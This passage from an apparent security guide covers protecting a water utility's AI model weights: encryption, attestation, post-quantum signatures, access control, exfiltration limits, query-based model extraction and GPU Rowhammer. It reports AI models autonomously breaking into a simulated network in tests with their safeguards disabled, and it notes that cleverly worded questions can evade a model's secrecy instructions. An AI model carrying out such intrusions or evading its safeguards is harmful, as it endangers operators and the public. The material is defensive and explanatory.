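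On the web, normally only the server presents a certificate. This is not enough for the utility's internal store, because any computer on the network could connect and request the predictor. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so the predictor's server can reject an impostor's store and the store can reject unknown computers. The HSM should also require mutual TLS before it returns a data key.

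TLS protects a file only while it travels, so the utility should leave the predictor in its encrypted package during the transfer. Sensor readings and failure scores need TLS too, mainly for integrity. Some old controllers don't have enough memory for TLS, but the utility can put a small gateway beside each one to encrypt the traffic, leaving only a short unencrypted cable inside a locked cabinet.

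An expired certificate can interrupt a service as effectively as an attack. The utility should keep a list of expiry dates, renew certificates well in advance and make sure the clocks on the OT network are right, since a server with the wrong date may reject a valid certificate.

### Transfer without a connection

If the OT network has no connection to the office, staff can carry the predictor to the OT network on a removable drive. The drive should hold only the encrypted, signed package. An HSM inside the OT network can have a key pair for this purpose. The approval computer wraps the data key with the HSM's public key. Only that HSM can unwrap it, so anyone who finds a lost drive can't read the model.

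Malware on the drive is the greater danger. The utility should use dedicated drives for these transfers and scan them on a separate computer at the boundary. The OT server should copy only the expected files, run nothing from the drive and verify the signature before loading the model.

A one-way link, or data diode, removes the need for a drive. It has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other, so data physically cannot travel back. Operators mostly use diodes to send readings out of an OT network without giving anyone a way in. Sending a model in requires a second diode facing the other way. That diode could also carry malware, so the checks on arrival are still necessary.

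TLS cannot run over a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, because the two computers must exchange messages to agree on keys. The sender must therefore encrypt and sign the package itself before sending it. The receiver also can't report missing pieces, so the sending software repeats the data or adds extra data for repairing errors. The receiver can then check the file's hash to see whether all of it arrived.

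### If the key service is down

Encryption adds a way for a model to fail. Suppose the utility later installs a model that ranks alarms on the control-room display. If the HSM at head office fails while the model is running, the model keeps working because its weights are already in memory. But if a storm cuts the power and the server has to restart, the model cannot load until the server reaches the HSM, so operators would be without it during the kind of event they bought it for.

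If an HSM is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such devices that failed independently would both be down for about 30 seconds a year. A regional power cut, however, can disable both at once, and some HSMs stay locked after a restart until staff enter a password. The utility has several alternatives:

| Arrangement | After a power cut | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
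| One HSM at head office | The model waits for the network and the HSM | An outage elsewhere stops the model |
| A second HSM at the plant, with backup power | The model restarts locally | The utility has another device to buy and guard |
| A key inside a security chip in the server | The model restarts without a network | A thief can take the server and the key together |
| An emergency copy of the key in a safe | The model restarts after staff open the safe | Someone has to be there |
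| Signed but unencrypted weights | The model restarts without a key | Anyone who copies the file can read it |

The security chip, known as a trusted platform module, can withhold the key if someone has changed the server's start-up software. This chip is the cheapest reasonable choice for the control-room model. For the pump predictor, one HSM is enough because crews can return to fixed inspections for a few days if it fails. It may be better not to encrypt a Level 1 model that keeps a machine safe, provided its controller still checks the signature. The model's weights are rarely worth stealing, and a missing key could leave the machine without its safety function.

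The utility should test the arrangement by switching everything off and starting again without the office network. This may reveal a circular dependency, such as an HSM that needs a login server that cannot start without a key from the HSM. The utility also needs a backup of the master key, preferably divided among several people, because losing the only copy would make every encrypted model unreadable.

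### Protecting weights in memory

A processor normally needs the actual weights to do arithmetic with them, so the server decrypts the model before running it. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs, which may be months, and an intruder with administrator rights can copy them from memory.

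Confidential computing narrows this gap. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of server processors, stop the rest of the computer from reading a virtual machine's memory. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory modules and encrypts it again on the way out, so an administrator who copies the memory from outside the virtual machine gets only encrypted data.

Language models also need a GPU. NVIDIA has offered a protected mode since its H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory, and software encrypts the data sent between the GPU and the main processor.

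#### Attestation and the release of keys

Encrypted memory is of little use if an intruder can load different software into the protected machine and have it print the weights. The key service therefore asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software is running on it. For the predictor, this would work as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads into the protected virtual machine.
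2. The key service sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that belongs to that chip.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the utility's approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

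With a GPU, the service should require a second statement from the GPU before it releases the key.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. An approved program with a bug that lets an attacker read its memory will still pass attestation. Each new version of the program has a new hash, which the utility has to add to the approved list before installing the update, or the model won't start. On an isolated network, the utility also needs local copies of the manufacturer's certificates and of the lists of withdrawn ones.

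Confidential computing is most useful to a utility when someone else owns the server, as in a cloud data centre. On the utility's own server, it helps mainly against an intruder or a dishonest administrator.

The vendor could also use it to hide the weights from the utility, by releasing the key only to the vendor's own sealed software. The utility should be wary of this, because it could no longer search the weights for a backdoor or compare an altered copy with the original. If the vendor insists, the contract should let an independent tester examine the model and should guarantee that the predictor keeps working if the vendor's key service closes.

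#### How much slower is it?

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical questions and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. The GPU did its arithmetic at about the normal speed, and most of the delay came from encrypting data moving to and from it. Small models answering short questions therefore slow down most, because they spend a larger share of their time moving data.

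In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss, with an H100 producing 4% to 8% less text with protection on. They also ran language models entirely on Intel processors, where protection reduced output by less than 10% and lengthened response times by less than 20%. Both papers used NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell GPUs run at nearly full speed in protected mode.

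At these rates, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take less than a second longer on a GPU, so speed is a weak objection for the utility. However, the utility may not own suitable hardware, and its staff would have to maintain the key service and the list of approved software.

#### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50. The equipment for TEE.fail, which works with the newer DDR5 memory, cost less than $1,000.

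The attacks exploit a compromise that processor makers made for speed. The same data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the connection can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect when the memory returns an old copy of the data instead of the latest one.

The most serious consequence is that attackers can forge attestation. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one, and a key service that accepts the forged statement releases the data key.

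Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. That is a reasonable limit for a product, but it means the customer has to provide the physical security. These attacks are difficult in a locked, monitored server room at the utility's head office, but not at an unstaffed pumping station behind a wire fence.

An attacker could also buy a processor, extract its key and use that key against a utility elsewhere. The utility's key service should therefore accept statements only from the chips in its own servers, not from any genuine chip of the same type.

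### Quantum-resistant algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the mathematical problems that today's public-key cryptography depends on. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand such computers (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*), and they run on ordinary hardware. NIST published its first three standards for these algorithms in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

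Quantum computers threaten some parts of the utility's system much more than others:

| Part | Effect of a large quantum computer | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted with a 256-bit AES data key | Known attacks remain impractical | None |
| Data key wrapped with an AES master key | Known attacks remain impractical | None |
| Data key wrapped with a public key for offline transfer | An attacker could recover the key | ML-KEM |
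| TLS connections | An attacker could decrypt recorded traffic and forge certificates | ML-KEM first, then new certificates |
| Signatures on models and device software | An attacker could forge them | ML-DSA or SLH-DSA |
| Attestation by the processor | An attacker could forge a statement | New hardware or firmware from the manufacturer |

The usual advice is to replace key agreement before signatures, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, while a signature forged in 2040 cannot affect a check made in 2026. A US executive order of June 2026 follows this sequence, with deadlines for high-value and high-impact systems of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

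#### Why signature keys are urgent in OT

The usual sequence suits office computers better than OT. Many controllers check new software with a built-in public key, and some manufacturers store that key in memory that cannot be rewritten. Because some OT equipment lasts for decades, a controller installed in 2027 may still trust the same key in the 2040s. If an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature by then, the controller will accept the attacker's software or model as genuine.

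Even a replaceable key has to be replaced before attackers can forge its signatures, because the controller normally uses the old key to check the update that delivers the new one. Once attackers can forge those signatures, they can send a false update as easily as the manufacturer can send a real one, and staff may have to visit each device to install a new key.

By contrast, recorded traffic about the predictor matters less each year, because version 3.2 will probably be obsolete before anyone can decrypt the traffic. The network diagrams and a language model fine-tuned on repair records may stay sensitive for much longer.

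Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 3,309 for the middle version of ML-DSA. The difference is negligible beside a 20 MB model, but it can be a problem for a small controller or a slow radio link. The utility should check for this problem before it buys the equipment. According to Matishak and Martin, NSA warned in December 2026 that buyers who ignore quantum resistance may later have to replace expensive hardware.

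### The findings of December 2026

Until recently, the case for replacing these algorithms depended mostly on guesses about when a large quantum computer would exist. Then AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, says that each company discovered such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms.

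The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They reported the findings to the US government first. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

NSA had already responded on 2 December by urging operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. That call does not bind a water utility. But in its press release, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, NSA lists critical infrastructure among the things that depend on cryptography and warns that adversaries are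 already collecting encrypted data. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed a faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly.

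For systems that cannot yet be upgraded, NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. Because of the secrecy, a utility doesn't know which algorithms have weaknesses or how serious they are, so it can't judge how much a larger key would help. Replacing the old algorithms is safer wherever the equipment permits it.

#### Could the new algorithms fail too?

On 30 November, two days before NSA's call, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, which both ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic's view that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, but called for a new look at projections in the field.

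These results are a reason to avoid depending on any single algorithm, but not to stay with the old ones. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends cryptographic agility as part of the migration, so that an operator can change its algorithms without replacing the equipment. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also describes agility as the real measure of readiness.

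The utility can apply this to its own model signatures straight away. It can sign each manifest with both an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key, and configure its servers to require both signatures, so that an attacker would have to break both algorithms. If the servers accepted either signature, breaking the weaker algorithm would be enough. For a controller whose verification key can never change, SLH-DSA may be the more cautious choice because it relies on hash functions rather than lattices, although its signatures are even larger.

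#### Should a water utility do this now?

In *Tomorrow's quantum threat is today's open door* (2026), Nolen Johnson argues that OT operators should first separate their networks, list their equipment and put basic controls in place. The commentary appeared on 24 November, before the announcements, but its argument still holds for most of a small utility's budget, because an intruder who can reach the predictor's server with a stolen password doesn't need to break any cryptography.

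New purchases are different because a mistake made in 2027 may last for decades. The World Economic Forum's *Why the energy sector must plan for post-quantum cyber security now* (2026) calls for early planning in the power sector, where much of the equipment is old. Its author runs a company that sells post-quantum products, but the point about ageing equipment doesn't depend on that. Adding a requirement to an invitation to tender costs the utility little, and vendors that supply US national security systems face an NSA deadline of 1 January 2027.

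The utility should therefore require replaceable verification keys and support for post-quantum signatures in every new controller, server and HSM. It can switch its TLS connections to the new algorithms when its existing software supports them, starting with connections that leave the site. For old controllers that cannot change, it should list which keys they trust and keep the controllers off any network an outsider could reach.

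## Controlling who can read, change or run the weights

Anyone who can get the key can read the encrypted predictor, and anyone who can get an altered file approved can change the predictor despite the signature. The utility still has to decide who should be able to do each.

### Permission to read, replace or query

A person or program may need to read a model's weights, replace them, or query the model (give it an input and receive its output). Few need more than one of these permissions. A maintenance planner uses the predictor's failure scores but never needs its weights. The server's software has to read the weights to load them but doesn't need to change them. An administrator can install version 3.3 as an encrypted package without being able to read it.

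For the predictor, permission to replace the weights is the most dangerous, because altered weights can silence an alarm. Permission to query the language model also needs care, because the model searches the repair records and anyone who can ask it questions can in effect read them. A contractor could ask which valves isolate a hospital's supply and get the answer without opening a file. The search software should retrieve only records that the person asking is entitled to see. Instructing the model to keep some records secret is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded question may get around the instruction.

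Anyone who manages the access rules can give themselves any permission. People who run the virtual machines can often copy a model's memory or swap its disk. The utility should treat both groups as having access to the weights, even if they never open a model.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Much of the advice on protecting weights is for companies that spent millions training a model. The utility has spent far less, but theft of the weights could still harm it.

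A stolen copy of the model helps an attacker craft misleading inputs. In the simplified pump predictor, a vibration reading of 4 and a temperature reading of 2 raise the alarm. Someone who knows the weights can calculate that lowering the reported vibration to 1.7 is just enough to stop the alarm (the score falls to −0.04). An intruder without the weights has to guess, and might try 3, which would still raise the alarm, or 0, which might look like a broken sensor. A thief who has the real predictor can search for such readings on another computer, where the utility has no logs.

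The weights may also reveal process data if the utility has trained the model on its own records. A fine-tuned language model might repeat passages from a repair report, while a small predictor would probably reveal much less. A theft could also put the utility in breach of the vendor's licence if the contract requires it to keep the predictor confidential.

The downloaded language model does not need such secrecy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), makes the same point about public models in general. But controlling who can replace the weights matters at least as much for a public model, because an attacker can download it, prepare an altered version and test it at leisure. The attacker then only has to get the altered file onto the utility's server.

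### Roles, attributes and a second person

Under role-based access control, the utility gives permissions to a job, such as maintenance planner, and everyone in that job receives them. When a planner moves to another department, the utility changes one entry. Attribute-based access control also considers the circumstances. A rule might let an administrator install a predictor only from a particular computer, during an approved maintenance period, and only if the registry lists the file's hash.

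NSA and its partners prefer attribute-based control where feasible. It would stop an intruder who has an administrator's password but not the right computer. However, the rules depend on accurate information. If nobody updates the duty roster, a rule based on it could lock out the engineer on call. For two models, the utility can use ordinary roles and add conditions only to the permission to replace weights.

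The agencies also recommend two-person control, which means that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. The utility should apply it to replacing an approved model, editing the registry, exporting unencrypted weights and changing the access rules. It can enforce the rule by giving one person the combination to the safe that holds the signing token and another person the token's PIN. But any operator should be able to switch off the predictor alone, because crews can fall back on inspections and waiting for a second person could do more harm.

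The benefit of requiring two approvers depends on how independent they are. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over any one approver's account in a year. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of taking over both accounts is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both approvers use the same computer, one break-in may be enough, and the chance stays close to 5%. The second approver also has to check something, such as whether the hash on the screen matches the one in the test report. Three people should be authorized to approve updates, so that an urgent one isn't blocked when one of them is ill.

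Administrators should work from a privileged access workstation, a computer used only for administration and not for email or web browsing. The theft of data from the password manager LastPass, for example, began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, according to RAND. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

NSA and its partners also advise operators to isolate weight storage aggressively, for instance in a highly restricted part of the network. The utility's internal store can accept files only from the approval computer and send them only to the model servers. Staff should disable any wireless or USB connections the store doesn't need. Isolation is hard to maintain, however. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, detected unintended communication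 about 300 times a year.

### A permission table for the utility

The following table applies these rules to the people and programs that handle the two models. The utility denies anything the table doesn't allow.

| Person or program | Read weights | Replace weights | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance planner | No | No | Sees the predictor's scores; asks the language model questions |
| Field technician | No | No | Asks the language model about records for assigned sites |
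| Model tester | On the test system | On the test system | Submits any input on the test system |
| Approver | No | Signs a new version, with a second person | Sees test results |
| System administrator | Encrypted files only | Installs signed versions, with a second person | No |
| Predictor's service account | Predictor only | No | Runs the predictor |
| Historian's service account | No | No | Sends real sensor readings to the predictor |
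| Backup program | Encrypted files only | No | No |
| Pump vendor's support staff | No | Deliver updates to quarantine | On the test system, under supervision |
| AI agent | No | No | Uses the language model with the rights of the employee it works for |

A service account is an account for a program. They are easy to neglect because people don't regularly log in to them, and their passwords may stay the same for years. Each program should have its own account, so an intruder who takes over the backup program doesn't also gain the predictor's permissions.

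The vendor already has its own copy of the predictor, so its support staff don't need to read the utility's copy. They may want to replace a faulty version directly, but doing so would bypass quarantine, testing and the utility's signature. If a vendor insists on permanent access for updates, granting it would give the vendor the most dangerous permission in the table.

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks with other software, such as opening files or filling in forms. If the utility uses its language model as an agent, the agent needs its own account, so that staff can distinguish its actions from an employee's in the logs. It should have at most the permissions of the employee who assigned the task, and usually fewer. Whether it may also act on equipment is a separate decision. The utility must also keep passwords out of any file the agent can open. Martin (2026) reports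 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, including exposed credentials.

### Zero trust in operational technology

Under zero trust, a system checks every access request by identity, context and risk, even if it comes from a computer already inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, warns that applying IT methods wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Many controllers can't identify individual users, and a wrongly refused login could stop an operator from dealing with an emergency.

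The guide's most important advice for the utility is to keep the login systems of the office and OT networks separate. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, has stolen login credentials from office networks. If the same credentials work in OT, the group can log in there too. The administrator of the predictor's server therefore needs a separate OT account, even if they also run the office email. The OT login system should also work without the office network, or staff could be locked out when the connection fails.

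Remote users should enter through a jump host, a closely monitored computer that is the only way in from outside. It can require a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, even if the old equipment behind it can't. CISA also recommends just-in-time access, which opens an account only when someone needs it. A pump vendor's account, for example, might work only from 9:00 to 11:00 on the day of an agreed repair, while the utility records the session. Approval has to be quick, since staff who wait too long may set up their own unofficial connection.

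Some old equipment supports only one account, which the whole shift shares. The utility can lock the room where the equipment is kept, store the password in a digital vault and change it when someone leaves. Newer controllers can restrict access to individual data points, so a program can read a pump's vibration but not change its speed.

For emergencies, CISA wants "break-glass" accounts that bypass the usual restrictions, with a limited lifespan and strict auditing. At the utility, such an account should let an engineer operate the pumps and switch off the predictor. It shouldn't allow anyone to install new weights, because handling an emergency never requires an untested predictor.

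### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report is the best-known attempt to match the protection of weights to the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of reaching and stealing weights) in nine categories. These include running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, entering the building and bribing or blackmailing employees. RAND found real examples of most of the vectors. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so an encrypted server is little help if an unencrypted copy of the weights remains on an old backup disk.

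RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks that target nobody in particular | Minimal permissions, multifactor login, regular updates, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Managed encryption keys, tracking of every copy, logs of sensitive access, outside security tests |
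| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Few routes to the weights, approval by several people, query limits, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

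The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates that have not been tested. Some experts also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

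#### Developments since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun drafting recommendations for that level. RAND also considered confidential computing unready for production at the time. It is now on sale, but researchers with physical access to the server have broken it.

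The follow-up *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 attack vectors and recommends dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to learn a secret of this kind, so controls on file copying won't protect it. The utility has such secrets too, such as how large a change in the readings triggers an investigation. An attacker who knows this threshold can stay just below it.

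AI companies report some progress. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to its weights and early limits on outgoing data. OpenAI says it has expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls because it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. These statements are too general to place easily on RAND's scale.

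#### Which measures suit a utility?

RAND wrote its security levels only to protect frontier models, the most advanced of their time, from theft. The levels don't cover open-weight models or the protection of integrity and availability, which matters more to a water utility than preventing theft. A utility could therefore reach a high level and still run a predictive model with a backdoor.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good general security practice, and the utility should adopt nearly all of them. From level 3, it should adopt restricted routes to the weights, approval by several people and protection against insiders, which also make it harder to replace a model. The utility can also afford the isolated storage in level 4 for two models.

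Some of RAND's level 5 measures would be dangerous in OT because they put security well ahead of availability. RAND gives the example of refusing to connect an outside device to repair a critical fault, and it also rules out any way to recover a lost key. A water utility shouldn't accept a long outage to protect a model that makes predictions about its pumps, even if an AI company might accept one to protect its weights.

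### Limits on outgoing traffic

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to copy them out, which takes the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed. The language model's original 140 GB is 1,120 billion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. Limiting the server to 1 megabit per second would lengthen this to about 13 days.

| File | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
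|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full precision | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Language model, quantized | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Fine-tuning changes stored separately | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Pump predictor | 20 MB | Less than a second | Under 3 minutes |

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and not burdensome, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first view for a very large model that sends out only short texts, because frontier models can take up terabytes and sending out one terabyte would take about three months at the slower speed.

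For the utility, the limit protects the wrong file, because a thief would want only what the utility added to the public language model. Developers often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file. The table assumes this file is 200 MB, which would take less than half an hour to steal under the limit. To make stealing the predictor take 13 days, the utility would have to limit its server to about 143 bits, or 18 characters, per second.

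The utility can instead restrict what leaves the predictor's server. Suppose the predictor sends an hourly score for each of 200 pumps. A separate gateway passes on one byte per score, in a fixed order, and discards everything else, so only 4,800 bytes get out each day. A thief who quantized the predictor to 2.5 MB and sent it in place of the scores would need about 17 months, and staff would soon notice that the scores were nonsense. Hiding one stolen bit in each score would be less obvious but would take more than 11 years.

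The gateway has to be a separate device, since an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit that runs on it. A data diode pointing out of the OT network doesn't replace the gateway, because stolen data can leave through the diode. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a USB drive or copying the weights from the backup store.

### Copying a model by querying it

A thief may not need the file at all. In the simplified predictor, anyone who can submit readings and see the score can recover the weights with three queries:

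- Vibration 0 and temperature 0 give −2.0, which is the fixed part of the formula.
- Vibration 1 and temperature 0 give −1.2, so the vibration weight is 0.8.
- Vibration 0 and temperature 1 give −1.7, so the temperature weight is 0.3.

Hiding the score gives only limited protection. If the predictor reveals only whether the alarm sounds, the attacker can keep the temperature at 0 and use each query to halve the range of vibration readings in which the alarm could start. For readings from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, the attacker can find in ten queries that the alarm starts just above 2.5. Ten more, with the vibration at 0, show that it starts at a temperature of about 6.67. These two points define the boundary, so the attacker knows which readings won't trigger the alarm. The attacker still can't recover the actual weights, because doubling all of them would produce the same alarms.

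A real predictor with five million weights is much harder to copy exactly. An attacker would more likely use its answers to train an imitation, a method called distillation. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to recover the models' embedding matrices, which are only one part of the weights. Its experts' views on the difficulty of extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

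The utility can reduce the risk by letting only the historian query the live predictor, so that nobody can submit invented readings. NSA and its partners also recommend returning no more data than the task requires and watching for frequent or repetitive queries. Planners need the exact score to decide which pump to repair first, but a control-room display may need only the alarm.

Normal operation also produces data that an attacker could use to build an imitation of the model. With 200 pumps and hourly scores, the utility collects about 1.75 million pairs of readings and scores a year. Someone who can read both the historian and the score log can copy these pairs without querying the model. The imitation would probably be weakest on failing pumps, the cases an attacker most wants to understand, because the records contain few of them. The utility should still restrict access to the log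 as carefully as access to the model.

A vendor that hosts the predictor will probably limit queries to protect its weights. The limit needs to be high enough for the utility to submit its weekly test readings.

### Which attackers must an operator plan for?

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and put in no deliberate weak route. The UK's NCSC reviewed the design. The result gives a small utility less reason to assume that only a skilled team could get through a well-defended network, and that such a team would choose a more valuable target.

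Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop people from using them for hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The network was a corporate one, without pumps or controllers. AISI has tested industrial control systems in a separate simulation, which an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step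 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category, "Elite".

To use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra in this way, criminals would have to get around its safeguards. Open-weight models are a more likely route, because anyone can remove their safeguards. The Decoder reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on an easier AISI network. If that gap held, attackers could have an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. AISI cautions that the earlier results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

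Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new kind of weakness. The NCSC's November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief*, warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

The utility should therefore plan for attackers with the persistence and skill of RAND's third class, even if it seems too small to interest a major criminal group. At $168 an attempt, trying 1,000 utilities would cost $168,000, so an attacker wouldn't have to choose between them.

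This makes controls that software alone can't defeat more valuable. An AI model that has taken over every computer in the office still can't take the signing token out of a safe and type in a PIN that only one employee knows. It also can't send commands through a data diode that points the other way, but it might be able to break into a password vault on the office network.

The lack of a security team also matters, because an attack of median length that began when the utility's IT staff went home at 5 pm would finish at about 8:25 the next morning. The utility needs someone who can respond to an alarm overnight and at weekends, either on its own staff or at a monitoring service shared with neighbouring utilities.

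## Detecting tampering, updating and falling back in operation

Access rules make it harder to change a model, but an intruder may get past them, and memory chips sometimes fail by themselves. The utility therefore needs to notice when a running model has changed, and to keep supplying water while staff repair the model.

The signature check at start-up does not detect later changes to the weights in memory. The server hashes the files on its disk, copies the weights into memory and then calculates with that copy, perhaps for months. If the copy changes, the files on the disk still match the signed manifest, so hashing them again does not reveal the change. Malware with administrator rights can write new weights into memory, and cosmic radiation or a faulty chip can flip a single bit.

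### What one flipped bit can do

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary weights, the value is:

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and exponent bits of 01110, or 14 in decimal, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

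The same flip multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. If the simplified pump predictor used this format, its vibration weight of 0.8 would become about 52,400, and every pump that vibrated at all would trigger the alarm. A flip in the last fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which staff would probably never notice.

Quantized models are still vulnerable to bit flips. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, but common formats multiply each block of weights by a shared 16-bit number. One flipped bit in that number can inflate the whole block.

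### Memory attacks on graphics processors

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring parts. Researchers have known about this in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card. The researchers flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000 and used some of them to damage five image-recognition models. In the worst of 50 attempts, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight reduced accuracy from 57–80%, depending on the model, to about 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect.

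Four more attacks followed in 2026. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 cards and found large differences even between cards of the same model. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge, which caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) went further, as the table shows. The table also includes two defences. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help to repair errors, and an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the computer's main memory a graphics card can reach.

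| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | Effect | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Ruins a model's accuracy | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards; none of 8 newer RTX 6000 Ada cards | Gives the attacker access to all of the computer's memory | ECC or an IOMMU |
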